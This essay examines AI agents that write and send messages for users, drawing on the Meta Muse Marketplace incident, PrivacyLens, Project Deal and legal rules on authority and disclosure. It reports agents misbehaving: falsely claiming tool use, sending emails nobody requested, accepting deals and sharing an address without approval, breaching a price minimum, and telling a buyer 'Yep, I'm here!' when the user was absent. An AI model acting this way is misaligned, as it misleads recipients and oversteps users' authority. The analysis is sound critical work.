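Screenshots are easy to fake, and even genuine ones would prove only that ChatGPT said it had sent an email. In a training review, Anthropic found early versions of Opus 4.6 claiming to have used tools that had failed or that they had never used, and ChatGPT could make the same kind of false claim. A copy of the email in the user's sent folder, or a reply from the FBI, would be much better evidence.

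ChatGPT's reported promise of "no more" such actions also gives little assurance, because an apology in a chat doesn't change the access the user has given it, which determines what it can send.

### True details that didn't belong in the message

A message can go to the right person and contain only true statements but still reveal too much. PrivacyLens, a benchmark published in 2024 by Yijia Shao and colleagues, measures how often agents do this. Each test case specified a piece of information, the person it concerned, the sender and the recipient, because a detail that someone would gladly tell a doctor may be inappropriate to share with an employer. The researchers turned each case into a short story and then into a record of an agent at work. The agent had already read the user's emails or notes and had to write the final message.

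Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even with instructions to protect privacy. Both models are now very old, so these figures are a poor guide to how often today's agents leak information. But models did better when asked directly whether sharing a detail was appropriate than when they had to write the message, so some leaks happened even though the model could have recognised the problem.

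This suggests having the agent ask itself that question before it sends anything. Suppose the agent tells Dana that the user can't do Thursday because of an appointment with an oncologist. The appointment is in the user's calendar, so a check for invented facts would pass the message. To check for excess detail, the agent would ask whether the user wanted to give a reason and whether Dana needs to know this one. The instruction "tell Dana I can't do Thursday" doesn't suggest either.

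Users may also be wrong about which details an agent has. The AI Downside reports that Claire Vo, another Instinct tester, received a summary of her inbox hours after she had cut off Instinct's access to her Google account. The assistant told her that it had stored her emails for later searches. This summary went only to Vo, but an agent with stored copies could include details from them in a later message to someone else, and a user who had disconnected the account wouldn't think to look for them.

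### Would a closer reading of the brief have helped?

A better understanding of the instruction would have prevented only some of these cases, although they all look like an agent failing to do what the user wanted.

| Case | What went wrong | Would a closer reading have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 writes the email it was meant to forward | Invented content | Yes, because forwarding requires an existing email |
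| ChatGPT puts three lawyers in one thread | Wrong audience | Probably, because people who want several quotes usually ask for them separately |
| Mac's finance agent posts to a company channel | Wrong audience | No, because the instruction already named the right one |
| Instinct emails without checking | Sending at all | Only if the brief asked for review |
| ChatGPT emails the FBI, if it did | Sending at all | No, because by this account nobody asked for an email |
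| An agent tells Dana about the oncologist (hypothetical) | Excess detail | Yes, because the brief doesn't ask for a reason |

Mac's instruction was already very clear, so the remedy has to come from elsewhere. He could have given the finance agent access only to the accounts it needed. An agent that can post in only one private chat can't post in the wrong channel, even if it confuses the names. But people buy these products because they work across many apps, and connecting each agent separately takes away some of that convenience. A less inconvenient precaution would be for the agent to check who belongs to a channel before posting there. If Mac had said "only me" and the channel included his colleagues, the agent would have had good reason to stop.

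In the cases where interpretation does matter, how far the agent should go beyond the user's words varies. It has to infer the user's purpose when writing to the lawyers, since a request for three quotes doesn't mention separate emails. With the missing email, focusing on the purpose may cause the error. The user wants Dana to have Priya's price, and an agent that considers only that goal might make one up.

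A guess about the user's purpose is fairly safe when it leads the agent to reveal less or to write to fewer people at once. It is much riskier when it leads the agent to supply a fact, add a recipient or send a message that the brief didn't mention. Leaving things out can also cause harm, such as when an agent books a restaurant and doesn't mention the user's severe allergy because it wants to protect their privacy. But the user can usually add a missing detail in a second message, while a correction may come too late if Dana has already hired Priya at a price that Priya never offered.

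## A sale agreed by Meta's Muse agent, and whether users are bound

In late September 2026, a buyer in Toronto acted on a deal that the seller had never seen. The seller, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology, had listed a used keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's new personal agent, deal with the buyers. He was trying Muse out "like a guinea pig", according to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026). Within a day, the buyer had come to his building to collect the keyboard.

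### What the buyer received

The blog Chatbots Behaving Badly gives the fullest sequence of events. Robb was asking 15 Canadian dollars, and a man called Usman offered 10.

1. Muse accepted the offer.
2. It sent Usman the street address of Robb's building.
3. Usman arrived at about 9:15 pm with his wife and daughter. He wrote that he was there and sent a photo of the door.
4. At 9:27, Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out.
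5. At 9:38, Usman gave up and left. He also gave Robb a negative rating.
6. Muse sent an apology from Robb's account and offered to try again another day.

Robb found out late that night, when Muse told him. "Just found out it told people my address and agreed a lowball price," he wrote on Threads (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*).

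It was unclear from the first reports whether Muse had broken a rule or Robb had approved more than he realised. David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, replied that in similar cases Meta had always found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb answered that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that Robb's screenshots couldn't settle the question.

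When Muse asked for permission to send Marketplace messages, Robb chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time". EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) reports that Robb learned, when he went through the activity with Meta, that this permission covered a reply template containing his address. Singleton said Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". The Guardian also reviewed messages from the exchange, so the story doesn't depend only on Robb's account.

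Muse also told Robb that it had treated his pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to share the address, and added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." A model's account of why it did something is weak evidence, and Muse may have been agreeing with an annoyed user. The messages and the permission setting are better evidence.

### What Robb had asked for

Robb's instructions were longer than "tell Dana I can't do Thursday". He gave Muse a pickup location, pickup times and payment options, and told it to keep conversations "short, casual, and human". The table compares his instructions with what Muse sent.

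| Message to Usman | What the brief covered | What it implied | What Muse supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of $10 | Answering buyers | Perhaps some haggling, which is normal on Marketplace | The decision to take a third off the price |
| The address | The pickup location | A buyer would need it before collecting | The decision to give it to this buyer without asking Robb |
| "Yep, I'm here!" | Short, casual, human replies | Answering a buyer who has arrived | A false statement about where Robb was |
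| The apology | Answering buyers | Courtesy after a wasted trip | An offer of another pickup, when Robb had not approved the first |

Someone who supplies a pickup address and times evidently expects pickups. Robb thought Muse would check with him before accepting an offer or arranging a visit, but his reported instructions didn't include this. A friend helping with the sale would probably have guessed it, knowing that somebody has to be home to hand over the keyboard.

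The instruction about tone may have made things worse. When a buyer writes "I'm here", a human seller would naturally send a short, casual reply like "Yep, I'm here!" But that reply is also a claim about where the seller is, and Muse evidently hadn't established that before sending it. An agent that imitates how people talk can also copy the factual claims in their phrases.

Robb's permission also covered sending messages, when it should have depended on what each message did. "Allow Always" let Muse answer a question, accept an offer or give away an address without review. According to EconoTimes, Meta describes separate checks before Muse makes a purchase, so Muse would presumably have asked Robb before buying a keyboard for $10. Yet it agreed to sell one without asking, because the deal took place in a chat.

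### Why commitments are harder to correct

By the time Robb learned that Muse had agreed to the sale, Usman had brought his family across the city, waited and gone home. If Muse had only told Usman that the keyboard was "barely used", Robb could have corrected the claim the next morning without inconveniencing anyone. Recipients take a commitment to mean that it is safe to act, so they may act on it before the user has read it.

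The agent's acceptance did more harm than "Yep, I'm here!", the strangest message and the one people mostly quote. Usman waited about 23 minutes, and only the last 11 came after that false statement. He wouldn't have made the trip without the agreed price and the address. An honest answer at 9:27 would have saved him 11 minutes and perhaps prevented Robb's bad rating.

Robb can't take back the address, even though it isn't a commitment. If a user withdraws from a sale, the recipient may be annoyed or claim compensation, but the matter then ends, whereas a stranger who has learned where someone lives still knows it. Robb lives in a building with security, but he told the Associated Press that this could have gone much worse for someone more vulnerable.

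How long a user has to correct an agent's commitment depends on how soon the recipient acts on it. Dana might not plan around a promised draft until Wednesday, but a Marketplace buyer may set off to collect the item within minutes. If the agent reports its deals at the end of the day, the user can still correct the promise to Dana, but it will be too late to stop the buyer.

### Actual and apparent authority

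Human representatives also make deals their employers didn't want, so the law has rules about when those deals bind the employer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, sets out the US rules. Courts often follow it, although it isn't a statute. In its terminology, Robb would be the principal.

A representative has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has communicated to them, that the principal wants it done. This includes smaller steps that the job requires. The test isn't limited to the literal instruction. If the representative doesn't know what the principal meant, what matters is how a reasonable person in that position would understand the instruction in context.

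A representative has apparent authority if the outsider reasonably believes that the representative may act for the principal, and if that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Suppose a shop owner privately tells an assistant never to give discounts above 10%, and the assistant gives a customer 20% off. The assistant had no actual authority to do so, but the owner put the assistant behind the counter, and the customer had no way of knowing about the limit. The owner must honour the discount, and may then claim the loss from the assistant.

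Neither rule fits Muse exactly. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as a legal agent. Apparent authority also assumes that the outsider knows someone is acting for the principal, but Usman thought he was talking to Robb. A court might skip agency law and ask how a reasonable buyer would understand a message from the seller's own account. It might also hold that a person who carelessly lets others write in their name can't later deny the messages to someone who relied on them. These approaches usually lead to the same result as apparent authority, so the two kinds of authority are still useful for analyzing the case.

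Muse's actual authority to accept $10 is doubtful. Robb had listed the keyboard at $15 and asked Muse to handle buyers, and a careful human helper would have texted him before taking less. But sellers of cheap used goods expect to haggle, and Robb isn't reported to have set a minimum. Muse's apparent authority is much clearer. An offer of $10 for a $15 item is ordinary, and the acceptance came from Robb's account, so Usman had good reason to think he had a deal.

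For another item, Robb had set a minimum price, and Muse seems to have suggested that he would accept $100 less. Meta acknowledged to Grantham-Philips that this was an error. Muse clearly had no actual authority to go below the minimum. Suggesting a price isn't the same as agreeing to sell at it, but if the buyer had offered that amount and Muse had accepted, the buyer could probably have held Robb to it, because a limit that the buyer can't see doesn't affect what the buyer may reasonably believe.

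Whether Muse had actual authority to share Robb's address also matters, though no contract depends on it. Robb gave Muse the address so that buyers could collect, which implies that some buyer would eventually get it; the disagreement was about when. Meta's review established that Muse's controls had allowed it to send the template, but that doesn't settle whether it had actual authority. Under the *Restatement*'s test, that would depend on whether a reasonable helper would have thought Robb wanted this stranger to have his address that evening, without Muse telling him first. Apparent authority isn't relevant here, because Usman isn't trying to hold Robb to anything by having his address.

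Nobody authorised Muse to say that Robb was at home. Unlike a promise, a false statement doesn't oblige the user to do anything, but the user may still have to pay for losses it causes. Under the *Restatement*, a principal can be liable when a representative with apparent authority misleads an outsider. The statement led Usman to spend 11 minutes waiting at the door, a loss too small for a court to give much time to. The same sort of false statement could be expensive if a buyer had paid for a van and driver to wait.

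Robb could also have ratified the sale by handing over the keyboard for $10 after learning what Muse had agreed. That would have made the sale as binding as if he had authorised it from the start. Ludwig makes a similar point about the sent folder, that people may take silence as agreement once the user knows about the message.

### Contracts that no person has read

Under US legislation on electronic contracts, there can be a contract even though Robb never saw the offer. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 text that 49 states have adopted, allows an "electronic agent" and a person to form a contract. Two electronic agents can also form one, even if nobody was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The definition covers any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without human review. Muse on "Allow Always" fits that definition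 quite well.

The drafters were mainly thinking of simpler systems, such as a website that accepts orders. In their commentary, they anticipated programs that could act autonomously rather than just automatically, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Section 14 also leaves the terms of the contract to other law. It establishes that Muse could make a sale for Robb, but doesn't settle whether Muse could agree to this one at this price.

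The Act's rule on errors protects people who make a mistake when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. Someone who orders 100 keyboards instead of 10, for example, can sometimes cancel if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. A user whose own agent makes the mistake has to rely instead on the general law of mistake, which mostly helps when the other party knew or should have known that something was wrong.

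US law wouldn't govern a sale in Toronto, but Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, 2000 similarly allows an electronic agent and an individual to form a contract. If a contract bound Robb and he refused to hand over the keyboard, Usman could normally claim only the extra cost of buying a similar one elsewhere, perhaps $5.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which countries can adopt as their own law, deals more directly with unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or ought to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

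If Muse had sold the keyboard for one cent, Usman would have had reason to suspect an error, so he couldn't have insisted on the sale. At $10, he had no reason to suspect one, so the exception doesn't apply, however surprised Robb was. The exception therefore protects users only from absurd messages. Most drift is plausible, because models are good at writing what a person might have said.

### Air Canada's chatbot

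The best-known ruling on false statements by a chatbot concerns a company, Air Canada. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

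Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. It also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded him about $812, including interest and fees.

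The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which depends on how much care the defendant owed and took, so the decision doesn't make everyone who uses an AI system answerable for what it says. Air Canada offered its chatbot to the public as a source of information about its own fares. It could have tested the chatbot against its own policy first, and it could treat an occasional refund as a business cost. Robb was selling one keyboard through an agent he had just started using. What reasonable care required of him is much less clear, though it may have included reading the permission prompt more closely.

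Moffatt was using a feature of a company's website, and some people would have double-checked its answer. Usman had less reason for doubt, because he got a first-person message from a named man's account. Robb also had less control than Air Canada. A private person's agent is therefore a harder case than a company's chatbot, because the recipient's reliance is more reasonable and the user is less at fault. The ruling also comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts.

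California has since barred the kind of argument Air Canada made. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, writes that companies there can no longer escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The law, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI that allegedly caused the harm, so a private user can't blame the agent's autonomy either. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or weren't the only ones at fault. The statute doesn't specify how to divide the loss between someone like Robb and a company like Meta.

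Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI and is a former senior US Justice Department official, also reports a proposal from Senators Hawley and Murphy to extend federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage. The proposal would hardly apply to an agent that handled a keyboard sale badly. A dispute between banks and agent companies is closer to that case. Banks reported in October 2026 that customers' agents were operating inside online accounts, and that one agent had called a bank to file a complaint without authorisation. The White House adviser David Sacks replied that people had shared their data willingly. Vogel thinks each side has a point, and that nobody has yet settled what authorisation means when software acts.

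### Agents that bargain for real people

One sale can't show how often agents agree to things their users would reject. In 2026, Anthropic published Project Deal, an experiment in which 69 of its employees, each with $100 to spend, let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how it should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals without checking with their users again. They made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods.

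Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got about $2.70 more on average as the seller and paid about $2.50 less as the buyer. People with Haiku rated their deals about as fair as people with Opus did, so they apparently didn't notice that they had done worse.

The experiment shows that an agent can bargain from one interview and produce deals that people will carry out. It provides less evidence about how often agents go past a user's price limit, because Anthropic concentrated on prices, the number of deals and satisfaction. The participants also worked for the company, had volunteered and, unlike Usman, knew that everyone was using an agent. If an agent made an odd deal, the two employees could easily call it off.

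Simulations test more directly whether agents keep to price limits, because the researchers set the limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had models negotiate the prices of 100 real consumer products, giving the buyer's agent a budget and the seller's agent a wholesale cost. Buyers' agents sometimes agreed to pay more than the budget, and sellers' agents sometimes sold below cost. The models are now old and nobody lost any money, so the experiment doesn't show how often today's agents do this. But Muse made the same kind of error with Robb's other item, when it had the minimum price and went below it.

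An agent can also obey every limit and still serve its user badly. A user who says "at least $10" usually hopes for more, and the Haiku sellers in Project Deal got less than they could have without necessarily breaking any instruction. A minimum price is a good safeguard because it is easy to check, but an agent can infer very little from it about what the user would think of a particular offer.

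### Who should bear the risk of a vague brief?

Some people think the user should bear the loss. The user chose to use the agent, benefits from it and wrote the brief. If a vague brief leads to a bad deal, the user could have prevented it by adding "ask me before you accept anything", while the recipient could have done nothing. Making users liable also gives them a reason to write clearer briefs. Meta has taken this approach on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that it bought. According to *Meta updates Moltbook terms to make users liable for AI agent actions*, users now agree that they are solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do.

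Part of this argument is convincing. Usman should be able to rely on a message from Robb's account. If users could cancel any deal by blaming their agents, nobody could safely accept an offer online, and some sellers would claim an agent had made the deal whenever they got a better offer. Recipients also can't see the user's instruction to the agent, so it would be unfair to make their rights depend on how carefully the user wrote it.

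But the user can owe Usman a keyboard and still have a claim against Meta for the loss. In the shop example, the owner honours the discount and then seeks to recover the loss from the assistant who ignored the limit. That recourse makes it fair to hold the owner to the discount. Muse has no money and can't be sued, so the user has no similar recourse unless Meta is liable in its place.

Another reason to make developers pay is that they are better placed to prevent the mistake, since Meta can change a permission prompt for everyone, while a user can fix only their own brief. Robb found the original Marketplace prompt easy to overlook, and he says that Meta intends to make it clearer. It would have been better to do this before the launch. By contrast, Fast Company Middle East reports that users who connect their email can choose whether Muse may only read messages or also send them, so Meta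 knew how to separate two kinds of access. Briefs are vague partly because companies sell agents as a way to avoid spelling things out, so it seems unfair to blame users for giving short instructions.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promised that each person "stays in control of their Muse and decides how much access it gets". Robb decided how much access to give Muse but didn't control what it agreed to with that access.

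Developers can reasonably reply that if they had to pay for every unwelcome deal, they would probably make agents ask about everything, and people would start approving without reading. Meta's executives said they were worried about this, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). A user who set no minimum and regrets a fair price shouldn't get a refund either, since no developer can guarantee that people will be happy with their deals.

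The better rule is to divide losses by what went wrong, and Robb's cases show how this could work. If Usman had collected the keyboard for $10, Robb should have borne the $5 reduction, because he asked an agent to deal with buyers and isn't reported to have set a minimum price. Meta should bear any loss on the item for which he did set a minimum, because clearer instructions wouldn't have helped. Meta should also bear any loss caused by the message "Yep, I'm here!", since users shouldn't have to tell an agent not to lie about where they are. Responsibility for the address is the hardest to assign. Robb typed it in and chose "Allow Always", but Meta's prompt let him think he was approving only replies when he was also approving visits. Meta deserves more of the blame, because many users would have read the prompt as he did.

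Some evidence suggests that a clearer instruction wouldn't have been enough. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, Robb says he afterwards told Muse explicitly to stop sharing his address, but when he had friends test it, Muse sent the address again. If that is accurate, the second disclosure can't be blamed on a vague instruction.

Few people will go to court over such sums, so legal rules matter less than what a company does when a user complains. Vogel argues that companies should decide before launch who will investigate an agent's unauthorised actions and how to compensate users. Compensating Robb needn't have cost Meta much. His most lasting loss from the failed sale was probably a bad rating as a seller, and Meta, which runs both Muse and Marketplace, could remove ratings that its agent caused.

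## Telling recipients that AI wrote the message

Reports in June 2026 described an AI agent that had emailed an embassy to ask for missing passport forms without being told to. It signed the email "an AI agent", so the embassy knew more than Usman did when he received "Yep, I'm here!" from Matt Robb's account. But an official reading that signature could easily assume that the applicant had asked for the email, or had at least seen it.

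A recipient might want to know three different things:

1. AI helped with the wording. The user decided what to say, and the AI corrected or polished it.
2. AI composed the message. Some of the reasons, feelings or offers may have come from the AI.
3. No person read the message before it went out. The user may not know what it contains.

A note such as "written with AI" could refer to any of these. Usman most needed the third, because he could then have asked Robb to confirm the sale before bringing his family across the city. Someone reading a letter of sympathy may care more about the second.

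### How labels affect trust

Liu, Mittal and colleagues (2022), in *Will AI Console Me when I Lose my Pet?*, asked 147 online workers to read 12 emails and answer questions about how much they trusted each sender. The emails were product inquiries, party invitations and condolences on the death of a pet. People had written all the emails, but the researchers told a third of the participants that the sender had used "a smart auto-complete system", and another third that "an advanced AI system" had written the emails on the sender's behalf.

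Participants trusted messages less when they thought AI had played a larger part in writing them. Condolences scored highest for trust under every label, although the researchers had expected people to trust AI-written condolences less than AI-written product inquiries, because sympathy seems harder to delegate. When participants thought AI had written the message, condolences averaged 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.12 for product inquiries.

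This doesn't mean that people welcome condolences from an AI, because participants answered different questions about each type of email. They judged whether the sender of a condolence was really concerned for the friend, but whether the sender of a product inquiry was likely to buy the product. Comparing different labels on the same type of email is safer. The AI label lowered trust by 0.41 points for condolences, but by only 0.28 for product inquiries and 0.22 for invitations. In separate interviews, all ten students thought it inappropriate to use an autonomous AI tool for very personal emails. One feared taking a sentence to heart and later learning that the AI had supplied it.

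In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why warm messages lose the most. They asked 119 people to imagine a message from a friend, John, who either apologised for a badly received community event or blamed them for it. Half the participants also saw a label stating that AI had helped to write parts of the message. Each person rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write this way. The researchers divided the first rating by the sum of the two, so ratings of 6 and 2 give 6/8, or 0.75. A message that reveals nothing about John's character scores 0.5.

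The apology averaged 0.75 and the blame 0.39 when the messages had no AI label. Both averaged 0.50 when the label was added, so the apology no longer counted as evidence that John was warm.

In a second experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth on a seven-point scale. The label lowered his score from 5.83 to 4.75 when he apologised and from 5.59 to 4.76 when he gave thanks, but it made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed others. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that a label weakens the impression a message gives of its sender, whether good or bad. The evidence is stronger for good impressions, because the label's apparent benefit to John when he blamed others was too small to be reliable in either experiment. The label also made John seem less competent. Most participants assumed that he had needed help finding the words or had been short of time, and very few took the label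 as a sign of bad character.

If the agent adds "I'm so sorry to let you down" to the message to Dana, she would give the user much less credit for those words if a label said AI wrote the message, and arguably the user never earned that credit.

Managers lose trust in a similar way. Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 professionals congratulatory emails with low, medium or high levels of AI assistance. According to the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, 83% thought a supervisor who had used little AI was sincere, but only 40% to 52% thought so when the supervisor had used a lot. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%. People were more lenient about their own use of AI. The experiment is poor evidence for the university's claim that employees can often detect AI writing because, according to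 USC Marshall, the researchers highlighted the AI's passages.

Liu's and Khadpe's labels described how much the AI had contributed, but not whether the sender had read the message. Recipients might react more strongly if they learned that the sender of an apology had never seen it.

### Breakup texts and other personal messages

Disclosing AI use is especially hard in dating, because the recipient is trying to find out what the sender is like. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) examined how people discuss AI in romantic messages, including on Reddit. Many users argued that the feelings were their own even if the phrasing wasn't. Recipients often disagreed, and one refused to accept "some fake apology from a robot". Negative reactions to disclosure far outnumbered positive ones, though people who feel deceived are probably more likely to post about it. Some couples used AI openly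 together, so they had nothing to disclose.

*From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports more favorable reactions from its interviews. Most participants thought that someone who consulted AI about a relationship was making an effort, and one nearly cried when she learned that her mother had asked AI how to communicate with her. All the participants used AI for such advice themselves, so they were a sympathetic group. The mother had also spent time on the problem, whereas an agent that turns "tell him it's over" into three tender paragraphs saves the user that time. A recipient who sees only the label "AI helped" can't tell which of these happened.

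### Why users stay silent

In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann summarise 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, including students, hiring managers, legal analysts and investors. People who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less. Their paper on the experiments, *The transparency dilemma*, reports that neither different wording nor mandatory disclosure prevented this. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology.

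Schilke and Reimann report that trust fell further when a third party exposed someone's use of AI than when the person disclosed it. They suggest that disclosing it may therefore be the better policy.

Whether a user gains by disclosing that AI wrote a message depends on the chance of being found out. Suppose disclosure reduces trust by *d*, being found out reduces it by a larger amount *e*, and the chance of being found out is *p*. A user who cares only about being trusted does better to stay silent if *pe* < *d*, or *p* < *d*/*e*. If being found out loses twice as much trust as disclosure, such a user does better to stay silent whenever the chance of being found out is below one half.

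For a single email, the chance is usually much lower than that. Chein, Martinez and Barone found in 2024 that people correctly identified whether a person or an AI had written a text only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A recipient who correctly suspects that AI wrote an email still doesn't have proof.

Agents send so many messages that at least one is likely to reveal that AI wrote it. If each message had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of 50 would is about 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An agent can also expose itself through its mistakes, as Muse did by claiming that Robb was at home while Usman stood outside. A user who regularly delegates messages to the same few people should probably tell them, even out of self-interest, though self-interest still favours not telling a stranger.

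Silence about AI use can also hurt people who write their own messages, since recipients may suspect them too. *Are you an AI?* (2026) examined clients of a crisis counselling service who suspected their counsellor of using AI. Counsellors who acknowledged the doubt and offered reassurance had markedly better outcomes than those who avoided it. They may have been better counsellors to begin with, but the finding suggests that evading the question is a poor tactic. If Dana asks "did you write this yourself?" and the agent answers "of course" in the user's name, it is no longer just leaving something out but lying.

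Lower trust isn't obviously a bad result. Readers who didn't know about the AI trusted Röttger's writers more when they had AI help than when they used their own words, so a label might only remove an undeserved advantage. But Liu's participants lost trust in emails that people had written without any help, so a label can be unfair to a careful sender, and users have some reason to resent it.

### What EU law requires

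Voluntary disclosure is likely to be rare because individuals gain from silence. The European Union has made some disclosure compulsory under Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The EU's later amending law, the Omnibus, didn't postpone that date, but according to *Operator memo* (2026), a compliance guide from a commercial vendor, it gave products already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks.

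Under the Act, the company that provides an agent has a duty to disclose, but a private person who uses AI for purely personal purposes does not. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the Act to agents that manage correspondence or negotiate contracts. Providers must design such agents to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for. This duty applies regardless of whose account the agent uses, so an agent that writes to Dana from the user's own address should tell her both things.

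The duty applies only when the AI system interacts directly with another person. If the user has properly reviewed a draft and sends it, Dana is dealing with the user, and the agent doesn't have to identify itself. The European Commission adds that it isn't enough for human review to be possible. A setting like Robb's "Allow Always" would therefore not remove the duty, because he could have looked at the messages but didn't.

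A separate rule requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect. It exempts standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the user's text. For a private user's email, the two rules together work roughly like this:

| What the agent does | Must the provider make sure the recipient is told? | Must the text carry a machine-readable mark? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the grammar of the user's email, or translates it | No | No |
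| Turns a brief into a draft, which the user reviews and sends | No | Yes |
| Turns a brief into a message and sends it autonomously | Yes | Yes |

Rewriting falls between the first two rows. A rewrite that changes a text's style, structure and meaning needs a mark, but minor polishing doesn't. By that standard, turning "tell Sam no" into four sympathetic sentences is much more than minor polishing.

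Providers can skip the notice if it is obvious to the recipient that they are dealing with an AI, but the guidance limits this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. Usman's case wouldn't have qualified. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means. A company might argue that an agent writing under its user's name is just a tool for sending the user's own messages. The Commission disagrees, and a company that ignores its view risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

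### US state bot laws

American states have mostly tried to stop businesses and political campaigns from passing off bots as people. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. It defines a bot as an online account on which all or substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person. Robb had presumably used his account himself before he gave Muse access to it, so the account would be hard to call a bot. A prosecutor would also have to show that Robb intended to deceive Usman, but Robb didn't know what Muse was writing.

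Utah requires businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI if the consumers clearly ask, and members of licensed professions must disclose this without being asked in some high-risk conversations. Someone selling one keyboard does not count as a business under this law.

Maine's 2025 law is broader because it doesn't depend on intent. It forbids using a chatbot in trade and commerce in a way that could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking they're dealing with a person, unless the consumer gets a clear notice. "Yep, I'm here!" would certainly mislead a reasonable consumer, but it's doubtful whether a private sale of used goods counts as trade and commerce.

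None of these three laws covers an agent that cancels a meeting, apologises to a friend or ends a relationship. The same message to Dana could therefore need a notice in Dublin but not in Los Angeles.

### Should everyone have to disclose?

Supporters of a general duty can point out that the recipient bears much of the risk and can't see how the message was written. Dana might plan her week around a draft that the user doesn't know they have promised. If she knew an agent had written the promise, she could check it with a one-line reply. Disclosure would also meet Ludwig's condition that the audience knows a proxy is speaking. Unlike a president's audience, Dana has no reason to assume that someone else chose the words.

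But a duty to disclose every use of AI would seriously disadvantage some people. Someone writing in a second language may know exactly what they want to say and use AI only to say it correctly. In Khadpe's experiments, a label made the sender seem less competent, which is the impression this person is trying to avoid. Someone who communicates through assistive technology would come close to disclosing a disability in every email. The European Commission exempts AI translations from the marking requirement for text, along with assistive tools that only transform a disabled person's own input. Both exemptions make sense because the content is still the user's.

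Labels can also become so common that people stop noticing them, which the Commission's guidance warns of as "banner blindness". If email programs labelled every message whose spelling AI had corrected, Usman would have seen hundreds of unimportant labels before the one that mattered. Overuse would also make real commitments look doubtful. When a user sends a promise they have read and mean, they want Dana to rely on it, and a label that suggests a machine made the promise gives her a reason not to.

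These objections are strong against labelling help with wording, but they barely apply to messages that nobody read before they were sent. If the rule covered only messages an agent sends without review, a person writing in a second language who checks the translated email would need no label. Labels would also be rarer, so people would have more reason to notice them. I think the duty to label should start with unreviewed messages that contain a claim or a commitment, which is roughly where the Commission has put it.

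The harder cases are AI-composed messages that the user has approved. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) points out that a teacher who writes to parents speaks for the school and is accountable for the assessment in the message. The parents most need to know that the teacher stands by that assessment, and a real review provides this without a label. But someone who receives a condolence letter assumes the sender put effort into it, and approving a draft doesn't supply that effort. Still, a law requiring people to label AI-written condolences would be intrusive and almost impossible to enforce. It seems better to leave disclosure to manners and have the agent suggest that the user write at least a sentence of their own.

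A rule based on review can also fail, because users can approve messages without reading them. In Röttger's study, writers changed fewer than a quarter of their AI paragraphs even when asked to correct them. If approval removes the label, a user who dislikes labels will approve messages as quickly as possible. The recipient would then have less warning than before, although the user would find it harder to deny responsibility for the message.

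### Signature lines, separate addresses and hidden marks

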